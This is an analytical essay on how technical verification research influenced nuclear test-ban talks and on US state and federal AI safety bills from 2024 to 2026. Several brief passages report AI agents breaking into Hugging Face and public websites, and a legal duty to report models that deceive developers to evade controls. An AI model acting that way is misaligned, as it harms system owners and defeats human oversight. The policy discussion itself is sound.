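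The experts recommended a version of the British plan. It would leave some events unidentified each year, 20 by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American one. The experts did not agree on who would decide whether to inspect these events. The West wanted to inspect them all, while the Soviets wanted a commission to consider each case, with a veto for every member.

The estimates for underground tests were based on Rainier, the only one available. In October 1958 the United States carried out more tests, the Hardtack II series, and in January 1959 it told the Soviets that the system was much weaker than the experts had thought and would reach the 90 per cent standard only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the number of earthquakes indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion was probably 700 to 3,000 a year, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet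 Union and China. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true figure for those two countries was about zero.

The Americans were right to revise a conclusion based on one explosion, but their revision was badly wrong and came after diplomats had begun negotiating from the first version. The Soviets treated the 1958 report as a binding agreement. Experts who give negotiators an early estimate could avoid some of this trouble by stating a range and saying when they will update it.

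### Experts who split by nationality

Scientists from the three countries met again in November and December 1959 to examine the new data. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, used the verbatim records to reconstruct the argument. One dispute was about how strongly an explosion of a given yield shakes the ground. With M for seismic magnitude and Y for yield in kilotons, the two sides proposed:

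American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The formulas give nearly the same magnitudes for a 20-kiloton bomb, 4.95 and 5.07, but for a one-kiloton bomb they give 3.65 and 4.2. The gap for the smaller bomb mattered a great deal because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviets' final estimate was 3,000.

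The Soviets had left out readings from stations roughly 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres away, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves. The Americans used every reading and accused the Soviets of distorting the statistics. A formula that a seismologist published in 1981 for the Nevada site gives a magnitude of 3.92 for a one-kiloton explosion, almost exactly halfway between the two sides' estimates. A later study estimated about 4.45 for the main Soviet test site, so the explosions that most worried the Americans would have been easier to detect than even the Soviet delegation claimed. Neither side could have known this in 1959, because the Soviets had not yet tested underground.

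Political scientists call experts who might rise above such disputes an epistemic community. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, defined this as a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. The scientists of 1959 mostly came from the same few disciplines, but they couldn't agree on which readings to count. Barth found that each scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the American team included both supporters and opponents of a ban.

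Barth found no sign in the official records that either side was insincere. Hans Bethe, a physicist who strongly supported a ban, helped present the most damaging argument against it, that setting off a bomb in a huge cavity might make its signal up to 300 times weaker. The Soviets asked why a country that wanted a treaty would study how to cheat on it. Johnson (2009) writes in *Unfinished Business* that scientists from the American weapons laboratories deliberately designed these studies to undermine the talks. Johnson had campaigned for a test ban, but the alleged motive is plausible because many of those scientists opposed one. Tests with chemical explosives in 1960 still generally supported the cavity theory, though they showed a smaller effect.

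### Vela and the negotiators' questions

By January 1959 the White House's science advisers had set up a panel of seismologists under Lloyd Berkner. Its task, according to the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, was to improve the Geneva system "without increasing the number of manned control posts". This limit made political sense because the Soviets had balked at 650 posts, and the researchers had to look for improvements within it. They proposed putting 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten, and adding unmanned stations in earthquake zones.

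The Berkner Panel also recommended spending about $18 million a year on seismology, which had been getting about $0.7 million. The Defense Department began the Vela research programme that September. Its goals, according to the National Academies' *Research Support History*, were to detect smaller explosions, find ways to identify them, and develop techniques for on-site inspection. The Geneva talks were stuck on these problems. Vela Uniform, the part of the programme that dealt with underground tests, helped turn seismology from a small academic field into a large one. The government also wanted to know about Soviet weapons, so it would probably have paid for some of this research without any talks.

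By 1962 the research that the talks had directed had changed the American negotiating position. Earlier estimates of Soviet earthquakes had relied on records from 1932 and 1936. Better data cut the estimated number of shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. Because it now expected fewer suspicious events, the United States reduced its demand for inspections on Soviet territory from 20 a year in 1961 to between eight and ten in late 1962.

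Vela's tests could also show whether a proposed treaty clause would work. In 1960 the Soviets had suggested exempting events more than 60 kilometres deep from inspection, reasoning that they had to be earthquakes. In December 1961 the Americans exploded a three-kiloton bomb about 350 metres underground in New Mexico. Seismologists estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres, so it would have passed as an earthquake under the Soviet rule, a flaw that negotiators couldn't have found by arguing about the wording.

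### Pugwash and the partial ban

Scientists from the two blocs also met unofficially, at the Pugwash Conferences. At the 1962 conference in London, three Americans and three Soviets suggested placing sealed automatic seismographs, nicknamed "black boxes", inside each country. Within months, the Soviet government took up the idea and agreed that foreign staff could help install the boxes. The Berkner Panel had recommended unmanned stations three years earlier, so Pugwash's main contribution may have been Soviet scientists' endorsement of the idea. Because the meeting was unofficial, they could help design a compromise without committing their government to it.

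The boxes narrowed the disagreement but didn't end it. When private talks ended in January 1963, the Americans thought seven boxes might be enough, and the Soviets would accept three. The Soviets offered two or three inspections a year, while the Americans demanded eight to ten. Research had helped bring these numbers closer, but Richards and Zavales think a compromise on inspections might not have saved the treaty, because too few senators seemed willing to ratify a full ban.

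That summer the three governments agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Johnson credits the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which had nearly led to nuclear war, with bringing them back to negotiations. Negotiators had argued about control posts for five years, but the treaty contained no verification system. Frank Press, the only seismologist in the American delegation, tried to meet Soviet colleagues in Moscow but was told they were all away or unavailable.

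The Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons. President Kennedy accepted a large programme of underground testing to win the American military's support. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, or about one a week. Johnson argues that the treaty made disarmament harder by moving the arms race out of sight. The treaty is a fairly strong example of a weaker rule using up the political will for a stronger one, though the alternative in 1963 may have been no treaty.

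Seismologists soon found the missing technique, which was to compare the waves an event sends along the Earth's surface with those it sends through the interior. When the interior waves are equally strong, an earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times larger than an explosion's. By the late 1960s, researchers could use this difference to identify events down to about magnitude 4.5, below the 4.75 limit that American negotiators had proposed in 1960. They would still have needed more stations in Europe and Asia for full coverage.

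Even after this discovery, the next serious talks on a full ban among the three powers did not begin until the late 1970s, and they failed. Solving the technical problem of verification took away the opponents' best argument, but they had other reasons for wanting to keep testing.

### Twenty years of preparation

After an expert meeting in Geneva in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes how other countries came to support their idea of a continuous process with a clear mandate. In July 1976, the Geneva disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which worked until 1996. Its task was to design a system through which countries could jointly detect and identify seismic events, while diplomats dealt with whether to ban tests.

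The group's first report, in March 1978, proposed a network of more than 50 stations that would send their readings to international data centres. Sweden's ambassador called the report a most valuable contribution, according to a record of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament. There was no treaty that would use the network, so the group kept improving the design through three global trials. In the first, in 1984, participants mainly exchanged short summaries of each signal over the lines that weather services used. In the second, in 1991, they could send full recordings. In the third, from 1995 to 2000, more than 50 countries took part and a prototype data centre in Virginia ran continuously.

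Negotiators continued to suggest research questions. In the late 1970s the three powers discussed putting seismic stations on one another's territory. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* describes how NORSAR, a Norwegian institute, responded by testing whether a small cluster of instruments could serve as such a station. Six seismometers within about two kilometres of one another located most events nearly as accurately as the whole Nordic network, and the design became a model for stations elsewhere. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, who wrote the account, worked at NORSAR, so they naturally emphasise its part, but the treaty's monitoring system does use such clusters.

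When the Cold War ended, diplomats therefore had a tested design. They drew heavily on the group's results when they negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996. The treaty provides for 170 seismic stations, about as many as the British had proposed in 1958, but the modern network can detect much smaller explosions than experts then expected their network to detect. The treaty also separates technical from political judgements, so the treaty organisation's staff collect and analyse the data, while member governments decide whether a country has broken the rules.

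The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to three. It can't enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and several of them haven't. In June 2026, the CTBTO, which runs the monitoring system, was still preparing for "when the Treaty enters into force" (CTBTO, 2026). Verification is no longer the main difficulty, since the network detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. In the United States, senators also had to consider, as Corden points out, whether the country's weapons would stay reliable without tests, and that concern can't be resolved with better seismographs.

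### Whether the experts moved governments

In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), Emanuel Adler makes one of the stronger cases for expert influence on arms control, using the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against ballistic missiles. American experts developed the theory behind the treaty, the American government adopted that theory as its basis for negotiating, and the ideas then spread to the Soviets. But Adler says the ideas were "selected by the American government", which also had rival experts to choose from.

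Most scientists at the weapons laboratories opposed a test ban, so Eisenhower similarly turned to a new committee of more independent advisers, who told him that a ban was verifiable. The opponents kept their own experts and took their evidence to Congress. Officials also considered how technical disagreements would look to the public. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records a meeting in January 1959 at which officials heard the Hardtack II findings. Someone there observed that if the talks had to collapse, the American position would look far better to the public if they collapsed over controls than over the link to wider disarmament. The remark shows that a technical objection could be politically convenient, though it doesn't suggest that anyone invented the findings.

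The experts' 1958 report led to formal negotiations and a pause in testing that lasted almost three years, though Eisenhower and Khrushchev were both already interested in a ban. The Group of Scientific Experts largely determined how the 1996 treaty's seismic network would work, and probably saved the negotiators years. Neither group of experts persuaded a government that was determined to keep testing. Haas expected political power to limit what experts could achieve. For AI, this suggests that research on verification will mostly help governments that already want an agreement. That help is still valuable, because governments may want an agreement only briefly.

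### Research ahead of the 1987 missile treaty

Vela began after the test-ban talks had started, and its most useful result came too late for them. For the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American researchers had worked on a verification method before the negotiators needed it. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Under the method, called perimeter-portal monitoring, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet factory to check that it had stopped making the missiles, and monitored everything leaving through the gate that was large enough to hold one.

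In a 2020 case study for a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Henrietta Toivanen concluded that the technology wouldn't have been ready in time without this early work. The case study may overstate the value of early research, because the laboratory develops verification technology itself and people rarely write case studies of methods that no treaty used, but the timing supports her conclusion.

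Portal monitoring had the advantage of suiting many possible agreements. It could be used to enforce any limit on objects leaving a factory, and the two countries used it again under their 1991 treaty on long-range missiles. AI safety researchers who can't predict which law will pass could favour methods that would serve several. A reliable way to check how much computing power a training run used would help to enforce a licence, a reporting rule or an international limit. VERTIC (2019), a group that works on verification, has taken the same early approach to nuclear disarmament by consulting on a new scientific group modelled on the one that began in 1976.

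### How AI differs

Governments owned the nuclear weapons and employed many of the experts. When American negotiators needed better data, their government could order a test explosion and pay seismologists to record it. Some people want to copy this pattern for AI, but private companies build the most capable models and employ many of the people who understand them. A government that wants to test a verification method on a real training run has to persuade a company to cooperate, pay for its own run, or pass a law requiring access.

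Company ownership makes verification easier in one respect, because a government can compel a company on its own territory to admit inspectors, whereas nobody could compel the Soviet Union to do so. Under an international agreement, each government would still have to convince the others that it was enforcing the rules on its own companies, and some governments might be reluctant to hold back a company they were proud of.

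Frontier developers are in roughly the position of the American weapons laboratories in 1958, because they know the technology and have reasons to oppose a strict limit. Eisenhower could find other advisers who knew nuclear weapons well, partly because the government had employed so many physicists during the war. A president today who wanted a second opinion on a developer's claims about its newest model would have fewer people to ask, and most of them would need the developer's permission to examine the model.

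Seismologists also had the advantage of studying something that doesn't change. A one-kiloton explosion shakes the same rock as much today as it did in 1958, so a method developed 20 years before diplomats asked for it was still useful when they did. An AI researcher who designs a way to monitor today's chips may have to redesign it before any legislature is interested.

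## What AI bills have shown about feasibility since 2024

Legislatures began voting on rules for the most capable AI models in 2024, which gave researchers feedback that private meetings seldom provide. A bill has definite wording, legislators and governors respond to it in public, and anyone can look up the result without relying on an advocate to report it. Working out which clause they were responding to is much harder.

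### California's first bill

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) in February 2024. SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. An independent auditor would have checked each developer every year from 2026.

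The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Kris Yotam's wiki. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting and was not based on enough empirical evidence. But he agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe and might have to act without Congress. He raised no specific objection to the audits or the shutdown requirement.

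Senator Wiener's office replied that the governor was criticising the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The complaint is fair, because conflicting criticisms are hard to act on when writing the next draft. A sponsor who took the governor's message literally might have extended the bill to small models, which would have drawn many new opponents.

### The working group and SB 53

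Along with the veto, Newsom announced an expert panel that included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, as California Compute reports. The panel published a draft in March 2025, invited comments, and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that June. It recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents, but it didn't endorse a particular bill.

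Wiener used the report in his next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) opens with findings that credit the working group with "sound principles" and repeat several of them almost word for word. The report named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key ways to increase transparency, but the law's version of that sentence leaves out third-party evaluations. Earlier proposals in the same session would have required audits and a "kill switch", according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations*, but neither is in the law.

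SB 53 is a useful test of the reasons Newsom gave in 2024 because it didn't fix the problem he had stressed most. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, applies most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and doesn't distinguish between high-risk and ordinary uses. It did demand much less of developers than the 2024 bill, and it had the support of the governor's own experts. Either change could have won him over, but the size threshold alone clearly wasn't enough to make him refuse to sign.

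The Senate gave its final approval to SB 53 by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan's *CA SB53*), almost the same margin as for SB 1047. Overriding the governor's veto of SB 1047 would have taken two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 votes in the Assembly, where the bill had received 48. The governor was therefore the decisive veto player, and a researcher who had surveyed only legislators would have judged the two bills about equally feasible.

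This was one of the more complete feedback loops in AI policy. Wiener wrote both bills. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors, and the first two had also sponsored SB 1047. The people who heard the objection also revised the proposal and brought it back to the same governor within a year.

### Four bills compared

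New York has since passed the RAISE Act, which it amended in 2026, and Illinois has passed SB 315. Both laws borrow heavily from California's SB 53. For example, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York and California require identical safety frameworks.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Written before training, published with redactions | Published framework that the developer must follow | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
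| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Liability | Damages, plus up to 10% of the cost of training computation, or 30% for repeat violations | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement |

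SB 1047 could have imposed much larger penalties than SB 53. If a developer had spent $1 billion on computing power for a model, a first violation of SB 1047 that killed or injured someone could have cost it up to $100 million, on top of any damages. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

The rows on incident reports also don't show a change in what developers must report, which a researcher would miss by checking only whether incident reporting survived the revision. SB 1047 covered any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including the theft of a model or a model acting on its own. Under SB 53, theft or loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July 2026 breach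 of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably have met SB 1047's definition. Whether it meets SB 53's may depend on whether the agents deceived anyone at OpenAI.

### What New York's governor removed

In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the RAISE Act instead of vetoing it. Legislators passed the bill in June 2025, the technology industry lobbied against it, and Hochul proposed a weaker version. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that she agreed to sign the original that December if legislators would make the changes the following year. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

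The original version of New York's RAISE Act barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. Morrison Foerster's account of the amended law lists no such ban. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and later ones $3 million instead of $30 million. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, even though California allows 15 days.

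Because Hochul named the changes she wanted, comparing the two versions of the bill is more informative than Newsom's veto. The comparison shows fairly directly that she would accept quick reporting but not the original penalties. The ban on releasing dangerous models disappeared in both states after a governor intervened. This is some evidence that such a ban is hard to pass, but it is weaker than two independent refusals would be, because the same companies lobbied in both states.

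### How audits became law in Illinois

On 27 May 2026, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires audits. The votes were 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July. Advocates had sought audits in California and New York, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that neither state's final law kept them. After California's SB 53, a researcher could reasonably have concluded that no state would require audits.

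The amendments are part of the explanation. The Daily Herald reports that legislators clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect companies' confidential information. The changes addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency, Anthropic and a group called Secure AI, which is presumably the Secure AI Project that sponsored SB 53. If so, one organisation used what it had learned in California in a new negotiation.

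The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* addresses these worries in its wording. An auditor must have worked with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result. A developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

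Illinois also gave auditors more time. Under SB 1047 the audits would have begun about 15 months after the governor's decision. In Illinois they begin about 18 months after the signing, and by then developers will have had two years of practice writing the frameworks that California requires.

But the revised audit checks less. SB 1047 would have required auditors to examine whether a developer had met all its duties under the bill, including the duty to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. In Illinois, auditors examine whether the developer has published the right documents, reported truthfully and followed its own framework, so a company with a lax framework could pass every year. Still, an outside auditor with access to internal records can find broken promises that public documents alone won't reveal. Whether the revised audit serves the proposal's original purpose depends on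 what its designers hoped it would prevent.

The Illinois law shows that giving up on audits everywhere because of what happened in California would have been a mistake, though it doesn't prove that Newsom would have signed a bill with audits. The law has probably also made audits more feasible in California. The largest developers will already be paying for one, so a California law that accepted the same report would cost them very little.

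None of the four bills requires a licence, but SB 315 comes close. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. New York has a similar rule. The statement mostly covers the company's owners and contact details. The penalty in both states is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid fee. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of at least $500 million. Neither state can reject a filing on the grounds that a model is dangerous, so the rules create a register rather than a licence. A later legislature could add conditions to the register more easily than it could create a licensing office from scratch.

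### The Senate's vote of 99 to 1

Congress came close to blocking such state laws before most of them existed. In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted by a margin of one to pass a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years.

Two days before the Senate voted on this moratorium, a weaker version seemed likely to survive. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter, had agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican who had criticised it, to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws, including ones that protect children. Anyone who asked senators' offices that weekend could truthfully have reported that the two sides had a deal. Blackburn then abandoned the agreement and moved to delete the clause, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

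The 99 to 1 margin exaggerates how much senators opposed the idea. Even Cruz voted to remove the clause, because its supporters gained nothing by defending it once it was certain to lose. Senators also had different reasons for removing it. Some wanted to protect performers or children, some objected to Washington overruling the states, and others wanted strict AI rules. A different version of the clause could therefore still have quite a lot of support.

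The moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025 offered almost no federal protection in return. Within a year, other attempts to limit state laws had followed. In December 2025, the White House issued an executive order that sought to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Blackburn herself released a draft bill in March 2026 that would override state laws. In June, two House members proposed a three-year freeze on state laws combined with federal safety rules.

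By early December 2026, Congress still hadn't passed any of these proposals. Most congressional staffers surveyed in late 2025 thought a law overriding state AI rules was unlikely in 2026, and they look set to be right. That was harder to predict than the lopsided vote would suggest, because the issue kept coming back.

### What moved and stalled in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the three-year freeze in a 269-page draft released on 4 June 2026. The draft would also have required audits of the leading developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Labour unions and consumer groups also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety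 group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Seven weeks later, a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, took the audits and transparency reports for frontier developers from the larger draft and proposed them separately (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Splitting a package like this makes the reaction easier to learn from, because a member who dislikes another part of the package can no longer cite it as a reason to oppose audits.

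The bill also shows how an incident can prompt a lawmaker to seek changes to a text within weeks. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, asked for new language on containing AI systems and for a committee session in September to amend and vote on the bill. A researcher who already had a tested containment clause could have offered it that August.

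By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on a federal programme to assess AI systems. In the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had a bill to require a kill switch that a human could activate. But Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, also reported that Speaker Mike Johnson didn't intend to act before the House left for a six-week recess lasting until after the November elections.

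On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent for his own kill switch bill. Under that procedure, a single objection can stop a bill. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Kennedy as saying that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections. He considered the kill switch the only idea Congress could manage soon.

Two years earlier, the shutdown requirement had been part of SB 1047, which opponents called too strict, and it had since disappeared from every state law. Yet Kennedy's version, like SB 1047's, left companies in control of the switch. He may have been wrong about its prospects, since kill switch bills were among those still pending in December. But a Republican senator considered it the idea most likely to pass, which is good evidence that the requirement hadn't been permanently unacceptable.

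The autumn is an example of an issue getting onto the agenda without getting a decision. Congress paid far more attention to AI safety than before, with new bills and new groups of members working on them, but no coalition formed to pass a general law. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found that even the talks in the Senate Commerce Committee divided supporters of regulation. OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself.

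Prospects were better in December but still unsettled. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes a new House caucus on AI safety, founded by two Democrats and Moran, and a proposal from Senator Elissa Slotkin for a joint committee like the one that oversaw nuclear energy from 1946. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Researchers therefore have a few weeks to suggest changes, such as a new definition, that a sponsor can make without a formal amendment.

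President Donald Trump can veto any AI bill Congress passes, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, so a federal law will probably have to be one he is willing to sign. In September, he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", but he has not opposed every government check on AI. His administration has a framework for early access to new models.

### What the calls for a slowdown changed

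In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to pace automated AI development. In September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown that month, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him.

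Solender reports that several bipartisan efforts began in the week after the employees' warnings, and that older bills gained new attention. The warnings may not have been the main cause. Hawley and Blumenthal's letter to congressional leaders cited rogue AI agents that had broken into public websites, and Subramanyam had been seeking changes to the FRONTIER Act since August. The warnings and the break-ins came so close together that nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

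The change in what people could propose is easier to see. When the Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress from 2023 to 2025, staffers stared blankly at any mention of a pause. By late 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders was calling for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, and had introduced a bill with Representative Greg Casar to create an agency for that purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed requiring outside testing and giving the government power to block risky training. He also suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

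The essential part of the licensing proposal is a power to block risky training, whatever Congress might call it. An advocate can now tell a staffer that the head of a frontier developer wants the government to have this power, which is a good answer to the objection that the industry would never accept it.

Companies' support also invites the objection that they are shaping the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" for this reason, Axios reported in December. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman, complained that technology executives write the laws that govern them and fund the politicians who pass them. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. An advocate who relies on companies' support therefore needs an answer for legislators who see that support as the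 problem. One answer could be to include a clause that the companies dislike.

Opponents also argue that a pause would let China catch up. Amodei partly agrees. He said he would accept a verifiable global pause that included China, but he thinks one is unlikely. He would combine slower development in democracies with tighter chip export controls. Nuala O'Connor, an expert on technology governance, told Newsweek that it was uncertain whether the government had any legal means to impose a pause on the whole industry, an objection that is more useful than most because lawyers can work on it.

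The support of company leaders is also general, so they could still disagree about who decides when a slowdown starts. They had already disagreed about the Senate talks that September. Researchers could learn more by asking each company which clauses of a written draft it would support than by counting endorsements of the general idea.

### Who gets to see a draft

Outsiders can comment only on wording they know about. California and Illinois publish amendments as their legislatures adopt them, and the California working group took comments on a draft. Obernolte and Trahan released their first text before introducing a bill, so dozens of people could object to it in a day. People can find out why unions disliked it without a contact in Congress.

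Other wording is shared only in conversation. The forum user ethanelasky (2026), in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, describes talking to people involved in writing a federal bill at an event in Washington that November. They were considering a system of government-licensed evaluators, which might have to be for-profit companies, wait before hiring people who had just left a frontier developer, and refuse money from funders with ties to such a developer.

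These conditions are meant to keep evaluators independent, but ethanelasky thinks they could exclude METR and Apollo, two of the best-known organisations that test models for dangerous behaviour, and could let a developer choose a weaker evaluator with the government's approval. The first condition seems hard to defend as a way to ensure independence, since a company that depends on developers for its income also has a conflict of interest. A waiting period is easier to justify, but few people understand frontier models without having worked for a developer.

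The event's rules prevented ethanelasky from saying who had described the conditions, and there was no written draft to share. In the post, ethanelasky still explained to other researchers what the conditions were and what was wrong with them, while the authors could change the text. This is a small example of feedback reaching the people who needed it. It happened because one attendee chose to write the post, which is one person's account of wording that may have changed since.

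A researcher who read the post could have pointed staffers to a simpler rule already in the Illinois law, which bars a financial interest between the auditor and the developer it audits and forbids fees that depend on the findings. A staffer worried about auditor independence could copy that wording, which the Illinois legislature passed almost unanimously.

### What the record of votes leaves out

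The bills legislators vote on are a biased sample of proposals because legislators choose which ones to introduce. Suppose they consider 100 proposals, introduce the 20 they think most likely to pass, and pass ten. Half of the introduced bills passed, but that is little evidence of how the other 80 would have done. Those 80 would have passed less often if legislators judged them correctly, and votes can't show whether legislators misjudged any because none of the 80 got a vote.

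No state has voted on a requirement for a government licence to train frontier models, so its absence from the laws is weak evidence that legislators would reject it. It may still be as hard to pass as is commonly assumed.

The bias can also run the other way, because some legislators introduce bills to draw attention to an issue without expecting them to pass. Sanders and Casar may have introduced their bill partly for this reason. If it fails, that will be little evidence of how a superintelligence ban would do with serious support from the leaders of either party. Forecasting models trained on past bills have the same weakness, since they can't distinguish a neglected bill from one that its sponsor fought for.

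When a bill does fail, it is hard to know which clause was responsible. Suppose a bill has five controversial clauses, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being enough to make the governor veto it, independently of the others. The chance of a veto is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If the governor does veto the bill, the probability that audits alone would have been enough is:

0.10 / (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 0.24

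The veto more than doubles the probability that audits are unacceptable, but only to about one in four. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the possibility that a governor would accept each clause alone but not all five together. SB 1047 may well have been such a case. If so, advocates could pass the clauses one at a time, and they might have learned nothing by dropping any single clause from the bill.

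Some bills failed without being rejected. The House took six weeks off in the autumn of 2026, and bills that its leaders never scheduled have no recorded opponents. A researcher who counts these bills as defeats will underestimate their chances in 2027, when different people will control the schedule.

Successive drafts of a bill often reveal more than its final vote does. If a clause disappears between two drafts, it was probably losing the bill someone's support, and only a few people were in a position to ask for the change. The published record on SB 53 shows that earlier proposals included audits and the law does not, but it doesn't show who wanted them removed or why. The three organisations that sponsored the bill probably know. A researcher drafting the next California bill could call them to find out, and they could also say whether the objection still applies now that Illinois requires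 audits.

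## Official channels between AI researchers and governments

A researcher who wants to know why audits disappeared from California's bill has to ask its sponsors. When the European Union wrote detailed rules for advanced AI in 2024 and 2025, the drafters published many of their reasons next to the text. Other governments and the United Nations also have official channels for expert advice on AI. What a researcher can learn from each channel depends on who chooses the questions, what the experts deliver, and whether anyone tells them what officials rejected and why.

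### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which arise from the most advanced capabilities and could cause harm across the EU. The Act describes these duties broadly, and the Code of Practice details how a company can meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

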